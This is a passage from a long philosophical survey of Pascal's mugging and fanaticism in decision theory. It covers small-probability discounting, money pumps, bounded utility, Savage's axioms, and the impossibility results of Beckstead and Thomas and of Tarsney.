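When the reasoner compares A with B, numbers 1 and 2 form a single group with a probability of 2%, so it considers them, and A wins by $20 to $10. When it compares B with C, number 1 is in a group of its own with a probability of 1%, so the reasoner ignores it, and B wins by $10 to $1. When it compares C with A, numbers 1 and 2 are in separate groups, so it ignores both, and C wins by $1 to $0. The reasoner therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

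Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that an agent who excludes an improbable state becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. A factory owner who could cut the risk of an explosion from one in a million to one in a billion for ten dollars would then keep the ten dollars. A tie-breaker wouldn't change this, because the ten-dollar cost makes the options unequal.

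### Small risks that add up

Yoaav Isaacs objected in 2016 that someone who ignores small probabilities will accept an enormous total risk for very little. Suppose a button pays you a dollar each time you press it and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing you. If you ignore probabilities below 1 in 100,000, you will treat every press as a free dollar. After ten million presses, your chance of being alive would be about 1 in 22,000.

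Smith and Monton reply that a reasoner should evaluate similar choices together. The reasoner then treats ten million presses as a single plan and rejects it because its risk is very large. This is a good answer for someone who knows that the choices are coming, but it requires a rule for grouping choices, and grouping outcomes raises the same difficulty. A commenter on Sotala's essay imagined that an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million risk of each of a million different diseases. Each risk is negligible on its own, but together they are a strong reason to eat better.

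The problem also arises when different people make the choices. In one of Kosonen's cases, an asteroid is heading for Earth and many separate defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. Suppose there are a million systems, each with an independent chance of 1 in 200,000. If they all fire, they have a 99.3% chance of saving the planet. But if each operator ignores its own small chance to avoid a small loss, nobody fires.

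If the operators counted their chances together, whether one operator should fire would depend on how many others exist, even if the others are in another galaxy and their success has nothing to do with that operator's. An operator with the only defence system would still let the asteroid hit.

### A small chance of a bad deal

Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, considers choices made in sequence. Discounting small probabilities violates Independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. Independence requires that if you prefer one gamble to another, you also prefer a 2% chance of the first to a 2% chance of the second, provided you get the same thing the other 98% of the time.

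Kosonen's thesis illustrates this with a coin toss that wins you $1 or loses you $1,000,000. Any sensible person would rather have nothing for sure. Suppose there is a 98% chance that you get $1, and a 2% chance that you face one of these two options, the coin toss or nothing. The last column of the table applies tail discounting with a threshold of 1%.

| What happens in the other 2% of cases | Gain $1 | Get nothing | Lose $1,000,000 | Value after trimming |
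|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing for sure | 98% | 2% | 0% | $0.99 |
| The coin toss | 99% | 0% | 1% | $1.00 |

Trimming removes the whole chance of losing a million dollars, so the gamble with the coin toss looks better, and it would look just as good if the loss were a trillion. Pruss (2023) points out the same oddity, that a tiny probability of a terrible deal can be a good deal. He argues that a smoother cut-off doesn't remove this oddity as long as the reasoner ignores some probabilities completely and not others.

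This leads to a money pump. Suppose the reasoner starts with the second gamble and knows that, if the 2% case arises, somebody will offer to cancel the coin toss for free. It would accept, so unless it prevents the offer, it effectively holds the first gamble, which it values a cent less. It therefore pays half a cent to prevent the offer. It could have kept the second gamble for free by planning to refuse. Tail discounting violates a version of statewise dominance for plans, because in every case the reasoner ends up half a cent worse off than under another plan open to it.

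Smith and Monton's reply to Isaacs doesn't help here, because the choices are not repetitions of one another. A defender could appeal to resolute choice, as a fanatic can. But if the 2% case arises, a resolute reasoner must take a 50% chance of losing a million dollars in the hope of gaining one, even though it could walk away and lose nothing. Kosonen finds this unacceptable even for a resolute agent, since the loss could be arbitrarily large and almost certain. This money pump is a more serious objection than the one against fanatics, because it needs only three outcomes rather than a game with infinitely many.

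### Knowing that the mugger is lying

The philosopher Frank Hong has proposed ignoring possibilities that the reasoner *knows* to be false, instead of those that are merely improbable. The reasoner assumes everything it knows and then maximizes expected utility as usual. You know that the mugger won't deliver a thousand quadrillion happy days, so you ignore his offer. Many philosophers think you don't know that an ordinary lottery ticket will lose, however long the odds. If they are right, Hong's rule can count every ticket's chance of winning in the million-ticket lottery while ignoring a mugger whose story is just as improbable. That matches how people treat the two cases.

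But some long shots are lottery tickets. If nobody ever knows that a ticket will lose, a ticket with a 1 in 10^30 chance of winning still outweighs any sure gain if the prize is large enough. Kosonen concludes that the rule can prevent fanaticism in all cases only if people can sometimes know that a ticket will lose.

That makes another money pump possible. Suppose a lottery has seven numbers. Ticket A pays a great prize if you guess all seven, and ticket B pays a modest prize if you guess at least five. You know that A will lose, but you don't know that B will. You hold B, and if you get five numbers right, somebody will offer to exchange it for A. You would then need only two more numbers for A to win, so you would no longer know that it will lose, and you would accept. But today you know that A will lose, so you pay to prevent the offer.

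The pump fails if, whenever you know something, you also know that you know it. In that case, you either don't know that A will lose or know that B will lose too. Many philosophers reject this principle, but Hong could accept it.

Another difficulty for Hong's rule is that nobody can know something false. If the mugger is lying, you may know that he is, and the rule then requires you to keep your money. If he is telling the truth, you can't know that he is lying, so the rule may require you to pay. Your evidence and credences are the same in both cases, so even an ideal reasoner couldn't work out from them what the rule requires.

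*Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, by Martin Smith (not the Smith who wrote in 2014), takes a related approach. It allows a reasoner to ignore highly *abnormal* possibilities, meaning those that would need a special explanation if they happened. A mugger having magic powers would need one, but a particular ticket winning a lottery would not, because one of the tickets had to win. This approach avoids the requirement of truth, but the reasoner still could not ignore a tiny chance of winning an enormous prize in a fair lottery.

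### Whether an ideal reasoner needs a threshold

Nicholas Smith argues for a threshold because practical reasoning can't require infinite precision. That applies to people and ordinary machines, but it has little force for a reasoner with no limits on computation. Sotala's reason also weakens as the reasoner's life gets longer. A machine that made a billion choices a second for a billion years would make about 3 × 10^25 choices. If each were a gamble with a 10^−21 probability of paying off, the machine would win about 30,000 times. It could still ignore a gamble with a probability of 10^−30, but only because it would eventually stop making choices.

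Monton's argument applies to an ideal reasoner. Unlimited computing power wouldn't save Pascal from a billion years of torture, because he already knows the odds when he accepts the gamble.

People have more reason than an ideal reasoner to want a threshold, but they can't apply a precise one. Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson's *Against the de minimis principle* argues that any such threshold either leads us to ignore things we shouldn't, such as somebody's certain death, or is impossible for ordinary agents to use. If someone is certain to die but might die at any of a million moments, the death can be divided into a million possibilities, each below the threshold. Tail discounting would count the death correctly, but only if the agent could list every outcome from worst to best with its probability. Someone who can't tell a probability of 10^−14 from one of 10^−16 doesn't know which side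 of Monton's threshold such a risk is on. The time it would take to find out may be a better reason to ignore the risk than its low probability.

An ideal reasoner could make the list and trim both ends. The remaining payoffs would then have a finite best and worst, so their average would always exist, even where de Blanc's theorem shows that expected utility sums don't converge. The reasoner would need a different tie-breaker, though, because the usual one relies on those sums.

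Tail discounting also does not protect the reasoner from the mugger unless vast payoffs from all other sources are improbable too. It applies to the value of the whole outcome, not to the difference the act makes. Suppose the reasoner already thinks there is a 1% chance of a future as good as the one the mugger promises. That future is then not in the tail, so the mugger's tiny addition to its probability counts in full. Kosonen describes versions that instead discount the changes an act makes to some baseline. These would dismiss the mugger here, but they sometimes violate stochastic dominance.

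## The view that utility should be bounded

If a reasoner's utility scale has a highest and a lowest value, the mugger has limited influence, even though the reasoner keeps all its credences and calculates expected utility as usual. If the scale runs from −1 to 1, a hypothesis with a probability of 10^−30 can change the expected utility of an act by at most 2 × 10^−30, whatever the mugger promises. The hypothesis still counts, and it will count for more if the reasoner sees evidence for it.

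A reasoner with bounded utility maximizes expected utility, so it satisfies Independence, and Kosonen's money pump against small-probability discounting doesn't work on it. Its expected utilities also always exist, even with a complexity prior. The main objections are to the values that bounded utility requires it to have.

### A curve that flattens

Suppose the utility of saving x lives is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/k)

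where k is a number of lives that determines how quickly the curve flattens. Each extra life raises utility by a little less than the one before, and the total never reaches 1. Saving k lives for sure has a utility of 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. A gamble that saves X lives with probability p, and otherwise nobody, has an expected utility of p × (1 − e^(−X/k)). It is better than the sure thing only if

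p > 0.632 / (1 − e^(−X/k))

| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Probability needed to beat saving k for sure |
|---|---|
| 2k | 73.1% |
| 3k | 66.5% |
| 5k | 63.6% |
| 10k | 63.2% |
| 3↑↑↑3 × k | 63.2% |

The denominator is always less than 1, so the required probability stays above 0.632, however large the prize. A 60% chance of saving any number of people is therefore worse than saving k for sure.

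The smaller the sure gain, the lower the probability a gamble needs to beat it. If the reasoner would give up only a millionth of k, the required probability falls to about one in a million. So, unlike a fixed threshold, a bound makes different probabilities irrelevant depending on how much the reasoner would have to give up.

But the mugger threatens a loss, and this formula has no lower limit. Killing 50 × k people has a utility of 1 − e^50, or about −5 × 10^21, so this reasoner would be much easier to threaten than one that counted every life equally. To resist threats, it needs a curve for losses that flattens towards −1, such as a mirror image of the curve for gains. Unfortunately, with the mirror image, the reasoner would accept a 60% chance of losing any number of lives to avoid losing k lives for sure.

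### Menger's faster games

Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that the utility of money grows like its logarithm. If we ignore the player's other wealth, this makes a St Petersburg game with prizes of $1, $2, $4 and so on worth the same as $2 for sure. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger argued that the problem returns if the prizes grow fast enough. The physicists Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, restate Menger's argument in order to reject it.

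Menger's argument uses prizes that grow much faster than those in the St. Petersburg game. Suppose the player wins e^(2^n) dollars if the first head comes on toss n. If utility is the logarithm of money, that prize has a utility of 2^n. Its probability is 2^−n, so each possible result adds 1 to the expected utility, and the sum is infinite. Ruling out all such games requires a bounded utility function, because if utility has no upper limit, then for every n some prize has a utility of at least 2^n, and a game with those prizes also has infinite expected utility.

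This argument assumes that an infinite expected utility is unacceptable. Someone could reply that some games do have infinite expected utility. Leonard Savage's axioms imply that utility is bounded without relying on this assumption.

### Savage's seventh axiom

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage published a theory that derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts, where an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. He showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy seven axioms ranks acts by expected utility. Fishburn (1970) proves the full theorem in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, including that utility must be bounded. Savage had originally thought the axioms didn't imply this, and his mistake was discovered only some years later.

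The first six axioms are enough for acts with finitely many possible consequences. The seventh extends the theorem to all acts, and it is the one that forces utility to be bounded. It says that if you prefer an act to every consequence that another act could have, you must consider it at least as good as that other act. This sounds harmless, but it leads to a contradiction if utility has no upper limit:

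1. Let f be a game whose prizes have utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.
2. For any single prize, however good, a version of f that stops at some larger prize is already better. The full game is at least as good as that version, so f is better than every prize.
3. Let g be the same game with a better first prize. By the same reasoning, g is also better than every prize.
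4. Since f is better than anything g could pay, and g is better than anything f could pay, the seventh axiom makes them equally good.
5. But g pays more than f half the time and the same amount otherwise, so g must be better.

A fanatic who always prefers an unplayed St Petersburg ticket to whatever a friend has just won is in the same position, and so must reject the seventh axiom. The proof also relies on the sixth axiom, which implies that there are events of every probability, and on Savage's assumption that every assignment of consequences to states counts as an act.

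Another way to keep utility unbounded is to give up the second axiom, which says that a preference between two acts shouldn't depend on states in which they have the same consequence. Fishburn includes an example from Savage's letters of an agent that satisfies every axiom except this one. The agent ranks acts by expected payoff and treats all infinite expectations as equal. Suppose it must choose between receiving $1 and receiving $2 if a coin lands heads. If it gets nothing on tails either way, it prefers the $2. If it gets a St Petersburg ticket on tails either way, both options have an infinite expectation, and it is indifferent between them.

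### Whether every gamble needs a utility

*Utility need not be bounded*, an online essay that a couple of journals rejected, attributes the bound on utility in Savage's theory to his broad definition of an act. It compares expected utility to the area under a curve. Some curves have no well-defined area, and mathematicians accept this rather than conclude that numbers have an upper limit. The essay describes revised axioms that Savage's theory satisfies but that also permit unbounded utility. They admit the St Petersburg game with infinite utility, though with a lesser status than other gambles, and exclude games such as a version in which every other prize is a loss. The essay adds that another established theory, by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, gives every prospect a finite utility without setting an upper limit. This is possible because the theory covers only the gambles that exist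 in the agent's world, and nobody can construct new ones at will.

A commenter objects that some people give these strange games a probability above zero and have preferences about them, so a theory that excludes the games has to leave out those preferences. The author answers that a theory that includes everything will have to give up some reasonable-sounding condition on preferences.

That is a fair answer for people, who seldom meet an infinite game, but it doesn't help an open-minded ideal reasoner. If the reasoner's utility is unbounded and computable, de Blanc's theorem implies that every act it could take, like the excluded games, lacks a well-defined expected utility. Excluding all such acts would leave it with nothing to choose from.

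### Good bets that add up to a loss

A 2025 essay, *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, defends bounded utility with an argument by the philosopher Vann McGee. An agent with unbounded utility can face an endless series of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. In the following version, the bets depend on when a coin first lands heads.

| Bet | Loses | Wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
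| 1 | 1 if the first head is on toss 1 | 4 if it is on toss 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5 if it is on toss 2 | 12 if it is on toss 3 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 13 if it is on toss 3 | 28 if it is on toss 4 | 0.125 |

If the agent accepts the whole series and the first head is on toss 3, it wins 12 on the second bet and loses 13 on the third. It ends up 1 unit worse off no matter which toss gives the first head. The stakes more than double from one bet to the next, so nobody could offer the whole series to an agent with bounded utility.

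One commenter compares this to the sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, which goes to plus infinity if you group the terms one way and to minus infinity if you group them another way. That doesn't mean there is a largest whole number. The commenter is right that the fault lies in the infinite sum. But an agent still has to accept or refuse the bets, even if a mathematician can leave the sum undefined.

The essay concedes that nobody has time to make infinitely many bets and relies mainly on introspection. When the author imagines improving a utopia, each further change seems to matter less, as if the world were approaching an optimum. By contrast, someone who cared only about the number of paperclips would value each additional one equally. This introspection may be good evidence of what the author values, but it might only reflect how quickly people get used to pleasure, as a commenter suggests. It also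 doesn't show that every rational agent must have similar values.

### Value and utility

If every life matters equally, a world with twice as many good lives contains twice as much good, however many lives there are. A bound on utility seems to imply that the trillionth life matters less than the first.

This objection assumes that utility measures how good an outcome is. In expected utility theory, utility only represents how an agent ranks gambles. An agent can hold that n good lives are worth n times as much as one, with no upper limit, and still rank gambles by the expected value of 1 − e^(−n/k). It always prefers saving more people to saving fewer, but there is a limit to the risk it will take to save more.

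If value itself is bounded, a stranger's life adds less good to the world when many other people are already happy. Bounding only utility avoids this claim, but the agent's caution still needs a reason. Money has diminishing utility because a second million dollars improves a person's life less than the first, but strangers don't enjoy their lives less when there are more of them. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* therefore asks for a reason to accept diminishing utility that doesn't depend on its usefulness against muggers.

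The caution can also be bad for everyone it affects. Suppose 10k people are in danger. One plan is certain to save k of them, chosen at random, so each has a 10% chance of rescue. Another plan has a 20% chance of saving them all. The agent chooses the first plan because its expected utility is 0.632, compared with about 0.2 for the second, even though the second would double everyone's chance of rescue. As in the case of the volcano, the agent can defend this choice only by caring about the guarantee that somebody survives.

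Wilkinson's Egyptology objection doesn't apply to the one-sided formula, which is a rescaled version of Russell's −2^−n. But if the agent uses the mirror-image curve to resist threats, its choices may depend on how many ancient Egyptians had good lives.

### Where to put the bound

Multiplying every utility by a googol would change none of the agent's choices, so the numbers at the ends of a utility scale have no meaning in themselves. The agent's choices depend on how much of the scale an ordinary good takes up. Suppose the five dollars the mugger demands could otherwise save a thousandth of a life. On the mirror-image curve this is worth about 0.001/k, while no threat can be worse than −1. If the agent's credence in the mugger's threat is below 0.001/k, it should refuse to pay, however much harm he threatens.

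| k, in lives | Credence below which no threat justifies paying $5 |
|---|---|
| 10^10, slightly more than the number of people alive | 10^−13 |
| 10^16, the number of future lives in Balfour's story | 10^−19 |
| 10^80 | 10^−83 |

If k is 10^10, an agent that assigns the mugger's claim a credence of 10^−16, as Bostrom's Pascal does, keeps its money. If k is 10^16, the agent pays when the threat is large enough. If k is 10^80, it would pay even if its credence were 10^−30.

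Balfour's mugger in the pub is harder to stop with a bound, because he needs to claim only that 10^16 lives are at stake. Pascal gives his story a probability of 10^−15. If £2 could otherwise save a two-thousandth of a life and the bound k is 10^16, buying the mugger a pint has more than 12,000 times the expected value of spending the money that way. A bound of that size makes a threat of 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths no more persuasive than a threat of 10^18, but it leaves the practical problem almost unchanged.

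Lowering k to 10^10 would let Pascal refuse the pint. But the agent would then also prefer saving 10^10 lives for sure to a 60% chance of saving 10^16, even though that chance is not tiny and the gamble would save 600,000 times as many people on average. A commenter on the 2025 essay says that a bound low enough to matter in practice looks like indifference to scale, while one in the range of the up-arrows would have almost no effect. The essay places the bound above anything its author hopes for from a good future, though not wildly above it. A bound at that level would let the agent refuse Yudkowsky's mugger but probably not Balfour's.

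If an agent already has complete preferences about gambles, those preferences determine the bound on its utility. But someone designing an agent has to choose the bound, and a small difference in an exponent can change whether the agent pays.

### Close to the limit

An agent close to its maximum utility has little left to gain. Suppose it has reached 99.999% of that maximum and discovers that the universe is a million times larger than it thought. It will accept at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing everything in order to fill the new space with happy lives. The commenter who compared McGee's bets to a sum calls the end of this process "utility death", in which the agent cares less and less about each new thing.

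Caution about losing a nearly perfect world isn't obviously a mistake. It is more troubling that an agent that believes the world already contains an enormous amount of suffering will do very little to prevent more, because its utility is already near the lower bound and can fall only slightly further.

An open-minded agent may not know how close it is to either limit, because it can't rule out enormous numbers of good lives in distant galaxies. If k is 10^16 and 10^18 good lives already exist elsewhere, saving another person adds about e^100 times less utility than it would if there were none. The agent will therefore act almost entirely on the possibility that the universe is fairly empty, even if it thinks that very unlikely. It could avoid this by counting only the difference its own acts make, but then it would sometimes choose a stochastically dominated option.

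### Growth over time

Peters and Gell-Mann think that a bound repairs the wrong part of the theory. They object to averaging over possible results that a single person will never experience together. In their main example, a player starts with $1 and repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. Expected wealth grows by 5% per toss and reaches about $131 after 100 tosses. But a player who gets 50 heads and 50 tails is left with about half a cent, because one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 0.9.

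One proposal is to choose the gamble with the highest growth rate over time. When gains and losses compound, this means maximizing the expected change in the logarithm of wealth. The logarithm then describes how wealth compounds, rather than how much people enjoy money. Menger's argument would rule it out because it has no upper limit.

They reply that Menger forgot the price of the ticket. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a player with logarithmic utility will never risk bankruptcy, and will never pay more for a ticket than their wealth plus the smallest prize. But if the prizes grow fast enough, logarithmic utility still recommends paying any price below that limit, even one that leaves the player with a single cent half the time. It also can't rank two games that both have infinite expected utility.

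The growth rule does protect people from muggers who promise enormous payoffs. If a bet multiplies the stake by any amount with probability p, and otherwise loses it, a player following the rule never stakes more than a fraction p of their wealth. At a probability of 10^−30, a billionaire wouldn't risk a cent. But the rule doesn't protect people from threats of total ruin. Even a 10^−30 chance of ruin makes the expected logarithm of the player's wealth minus infinity, so the player would hand over everything except the last cent to avoid it.

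Peters and Gell-Mann designed their rule for wealth that a person can keep reinvesting, and they say it gives little insight into one-off gambles. The mugger's offer is a one-off gamble, and nobody can reinvest the lives he promises to spare. They also argue that the amount of anything physical is finite, so its usefulness is finite too, and utility needs no bound of its own. But an open-minded reasoner doesn't know that limit, and Yudkowsky's mugger claims powers from outside the physical world the reasoner can observe.

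## Whether any consistent rule can limit small probabilities

Small-probability discounting and bounded utility can both turn the mugger away, and both have awkward consequences. One might hope to avoid these by choosing a better threshold or a better bound. Beckstead and Thomas prove that some awkwardness will always remain, because every theory that ranks uncertain options must have at least one of three properties:

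- *Recklessness*: for any sure payoff and any probability above zero, some finite payoff at that probability is better. This is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism.
- *Timidity*: for some payoff, no increase in its size can make up for a slight cut in its probability.
- *Non-transitivity*: A can be better than B, and B better than C, although A is not better than C.

The proof generalises the devil's 50,000 swaps to show that any transitive theory that isn't timid must be reckless. It works whether a "slight" cut in probability is 0.1% or a billionth of that, because smaller cuts only mean more swaps. The proof doesn't use utility, so it also covers theories that reject expected utility.

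Being unsure which theory is right may not help either. Suppose someone is 99% confident in a timid theory and 1% confident in a reckless one, and ranks options by a weighted average of the values the two theories assign, as many philosophers recommend. The reckless theory's values have no upper limit, so a large enough prize will outweigh the timid theory's values. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that on this approach, anyone with any credence in a reckless theory must be reckless too.

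### A lottery that is better than itself

Unbounded utility causes problems even if we give up transitivity. In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano published impossibility results that assume neither transitivity nor that every pair of options can be compared. The following lottery illustrates the argument for someone who values each life equally.

| Lives saved | Probability | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
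| 0 | 1/3 | 1 life for sure |
| 1 | 1/3 | 50% chance of 3 lives, otherwise 0 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 50% chance of 7 lives, otherwise 0 |
| 7 | 1/12 | 50% chance of 15 lives, otherwise 0 |
| … | … | … |

Every replacement is an improvement, since each prize is more than twice the one before. But making all the replacements at once gives back the original lottery. The chance of saving nobody is half of 2/3, or 1/3. The chance of saving one life is the old chance of saving nobody, also 1/3. The chance of saving three is half the old chance of saving one, and so on. If improving every possible result improves a lottery, then this lottery is better than itself.

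Christiano thought that people who keep unbounded utilities would probably have to stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty. A less drastic reply is that improving every outcome of a lottery is sure to improve the lottery only if it has finitely many outcomes. Fanatics usually defend their view this way. The usual weakness of this defence is that a reasoner with a complexity prior always faces infinitely many outcomes.

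### What timidity costs

Bounded utility avoids Christiano's contradiction by being timid. Timidity can make a choice depend on things that the choice doesn't affect, and Beckstead and Thomas show how extreme this can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a distant galaxy contains 400 billion happy lives, which we cannot affect. We can carry out one of two plans, which succeed in different circumstances.

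| Total happy lives | Galaxy inhabited (50%) | Galaxy empty and a rare event happens (1 in 10 trillion) | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither plan | 4 × 10^11 | 0 | 0 |
| Small plan | 4 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^11 | 0 |
| Large plan | 4 × 10^11 + 4 × 10^23 | 0 | 0 |

The large plan would create a trillion times as many lives as the small one, and it is five trillion times as likely to succeed. Yet a reasoner with the utility function 1 − e^(−x/k), where k is 10 billion, prefers the small plan. If the galaxy is inhabited, utility is already within about 4 × 10^−18 of its maximum, so the large plan can add almost no utility. The same reasoner would choose the large plan if the galaxy were certainly empty.

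This utility function avoids Wilkinson's objection about ancient Egypt but not this one, because here the unaffected lives exist only in cases where the large plan works. If lives in remote places count, every timid theory implies a similar verdict in some case.

Beckstead and Thomas add that bounded utility, unlike tail discounting, can require extreme caution even when no probability is small. Suppose ten billion years of happy life would bring you very close to the upper limit of utility. A coin toss will give you either those years or an hour of misery. You can raise the good result to 10^80 years if you accept one more second of misery in the bad one. Under this bounded utility function, you should refuse, because the extra years would add less utility than the extra second would take away.

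A bound on utility doesn't rule out every long shot either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was good too. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if a conspiracy had hidden a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is already so near the upper limit of utility that benefiting everyone adds almost nothing. A reasoner with bounded utility may therefore choose the second policy, although it will almost certainly help nobody.

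### Small differences in probability

Most arguments about fanaticism compare a sure good with a tiny chance of something better. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), Tarsney points out that real choices seldom look like this. A voter's candidate usually has a reasonable chance of winning anyway, and one vote raises that chance very slightly. If the voter stays at home to watch television instead, they get an hour's enjoyment whoever wins. They must choose between a small improvement to every possible outcome and a small shift of probability from a bad outcome to a good one. A donor faces the same kind of choice between helping poor people now and slightly reducing the risk of human extinction.

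Tarsney therefore distinguishes two theses. Narrow anti-fanaticism requires a reasoner to prefer some sure good to a chance at any prize, however large, if the chance is small enough and the outcome of not winning is bad enough. General anti-fanaticism requires that there be some improvement and some probability such that the reasoner would always rather make that improvement to every possible outcome than move that much probability, or less, from one outcome to a better one. This must hold however much better the second outcome is and however probable it already was. Both theses have matching versions for losses.

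General anti-fanaticism is what people seem to want when they object to spending money on a minute reduction in extinction risk. Tarsney proves that it conflicts with three weak principles:

- *Acyclicity*: strict preferences never form a circle.
- *Minimal dominance*: if one outcome is better than another, a reasoner prefers getting the first for sure to getting the second for sure.
- *No best outcome*: any outcome could be better. The version for losses assumes instead that any outcome could be worse.

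The third principle doesn't say that value is unbounded. It is enough that one more happy day always makes things slightly better.

### A million trades

Suppose a reasoner would always rather add a year of happy life to every possible outcome than move a one-in-a-million chance from a worse outcome to a better one. The reasoner can choose among these tickets, each of which gives a number of happy years that depends on the roll of a fair million-sided die.

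| Ticket | Die shows 1 | Die shows 2 | Die shows 3 | … | Die shows 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,001 | 1,000,001 | 1,000,001 | … | 1,000,001 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,002 | 1,000,002 | … | 1,000,002 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1,000,003 | … | 1,000,003 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | … | 1,000,000 |

Tickets 0 and 1 can both be made from a ticket that pays nothing if the die shows 1 and 1,000,001 years otherwise. Adding a year to every result gives ticket 1, and removing the one-in-a-million chance of getting nothing gives ticket 0. The reasoner prefers the extra year, so it prefers ticket 1 to ticket 0. By the same reasoning, it prefers ticket 2 to ticket 1, and so on up to the last ticket. The last ticket gives 1,000,000 years for certain and ticket 0 gives 1,000,001. By minimal dominance, the reasoner therefore prefers ticket 0 to the last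 ticket, so its preferences form a cycle.

The argument is the same for a larger improvement, such as twenty years or a thousand lives saved, if one year seems too small to justify the rule. Lowering the probability threshold makes the circle longer. A reasoner that ignores only probability differences below 10^−15 need not have any circle shorter than 10^15 steps, and a swindler would struggle to arrange that many trades.

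Tarsney thinks acyclicity is the easiest of the three principles to give up, though still a serious loss, and describes a rule that violates it. The rule orders each option's possible results from worst to best and compares the options percentile by percentile. If one option is better at every percentile outside a tiny range, the rule selects it, however much worse it is within that range. The rule fits the common reaction to long shots better than tail discounting does, but it recommends making all million trades.

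One could instead deny minimal dominance by giving maximum utility to every outcome above some level, such as a trillion people living long, happy lives. The reasoner would then be indifferent between the certainty of a trillion happy lives and the certainty of two trillion. Tarsney finds this implausible, and it is hard to see why a desire to avoid long shots should mean that the second trillion lives add no value.

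### Why a bound is only a partial answer

A standard bounded utility function satisfies narrow anti-fanaticism, as the flattening curve showed. If better outcomes always have higher utility, it also respects all three of Tarsney's principles, so it can't satisfy general anti-fanaticism.

Suppose the future will contain either 400 billion good lives or none if extinction comes early. With k at 10 billion, saving a thousand extra lives adds a ten-millionth of a unit of utility if extinction happens and almost nothing if it doesn't. Reducing the risk of extinction adds about one unit times the reduction in probability.

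| Risk of extinction | Cut in the risk worth as much as saving 1,000 lives |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10^−9 |
| 1 in a million | 10^−13 |
| 1 in a trillion | 10^−19 |

A reasoner with bounded utility will let a thousand people die for a smaller reduction in the risk of disaster when the world is already safer. The bound limits how much a disaster can count, but it also shrinks the value of saving lives in a world that is doing well, and here the second effect is larger. Tail discounting has a similar gap for any disaster probable enough to lie outside the tail.

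Tarsney also proves that if a reasoner's preferences are complete, meaning that it can compare any two options, and transitive, then for every improvement and every probability, however small, there is some case in which it prefers a shift of that probability or less to the improvement. This is much weaker than fanaticism, since it holds even for a reasoner with bounded utility, but it means that such a reasoner must sometimes prefer long shots.

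### Weighting risk by the stakes

A less simple treatment of risk might avoid the trouble, but Buchak's theory can lead a reasoner to give up some value to avoid a coin toss between two options it values equally. Suppose a cautious reasoner follows the theory and squares the chance of doing well. A 50% chance of 100 units, and otherwise nothing, is then worth 25, the same as 25 for sure. But if a fair coin decides which of these two options the reasoner gets, the combination is worth only 18.75.

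Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *Rational risk-aversion*, argue that this violates a compelling principle called Betweenness, which says that you should be indifferent to randomising between options you value equally. They also object that neither Buchak's theory nor expected utility theory lets someone's attitude to risk depend on how much is at stake. They defend an alternative in which each outcome has a weight, w, as well as a utility:

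value = (p₁w₁u₁ + p₂w₂u₂ + …) / (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …)

A cautious reasoner gives better outcomes lower weights. An option's value is a weighted average, so mixing two options of equal value leaves the value unchanged, as Betweenness requires.

This theory can avoid narrow fanaticism without limiting utility. Suppose the outcome in which nobody is saved has a weight of 1 and a utility of 0, and weights fall fast enough as utility rises that weight times utility never exceeds a billion. A one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of people is then worth at most about 1,000 lives.

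In *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024), Bottomley and Williamson resist Wilkinson's argument by letting attitudes to risk depend on the stakes. Wilkinson found it absurd that multiplying every payoff by 1,000 could reverse a preference. They think a reasonable person may well be more cautious with a thousand lives than with one.

That is a good answer to the argument from scale. But any theory that ranks options by a single number has acyclic preferences. If such a theory also respects minimal dominance, Tarsney's theorem applies to it, so changing the weights can't produce general anti-fanaticism.

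### Leaving some choices open

Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should adopt permissivism, the view that rationality requires neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical preferences. Permissivism allows a reasoner to have no preference between some long shots and some sure improvements.

Such a reasoner begins with only one preference among the circle of tickets, for ticket 0 over the last ticket. Each time it accepts a trade, it adopts a preference for the new ticket and keeps its later choices consistent with the earlier ones. It can make 999,999 trades but must refuse to trade for the last ticket, because it now ranks the ticket it holds at least as high as ticket 0, which it prefers to the last ticket.

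This avoids a certain loss, but the reasoner still almost certainly loses two years. It began with a guaranteed 1,000,001 years and ends with a ticket that gives two million years if the die shows a million and 999,999 years otherwise. In return for the likely loss, it gets a one-in-a-million chance of gaining about a million years.

A fuller version of the view, from 2026, permits incomplete preferences and maximising any bounded utility function that gives better outcomes higher utility. It prohibits general anti-fanaticism because of the circle, and narrow fanaticism because a fanatic will pay to avoid trading away a St Petersburg prize. It treats preferences as intentions about future choices and requires that they never commit the reasoner to a plan that another available plan stochastically dominates. A reasoner may maximise expected value in one choice after another without deciding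 in advance where to stop, as long as it doesn't intend to continue no matter what happens.

If a rational agent must be able to compare any two options, the case against fanaticism becomes a case for narrow anti-fanaticism, and there is much less room for permissivism, the middle position. Permissivists must also reject Anteriority, the principle about giving everyone the same chances. And they must accept that someone can rationally give up a certain utopia for a one-in-a-googol chance of something better, although most people find that choice plainly irrational.

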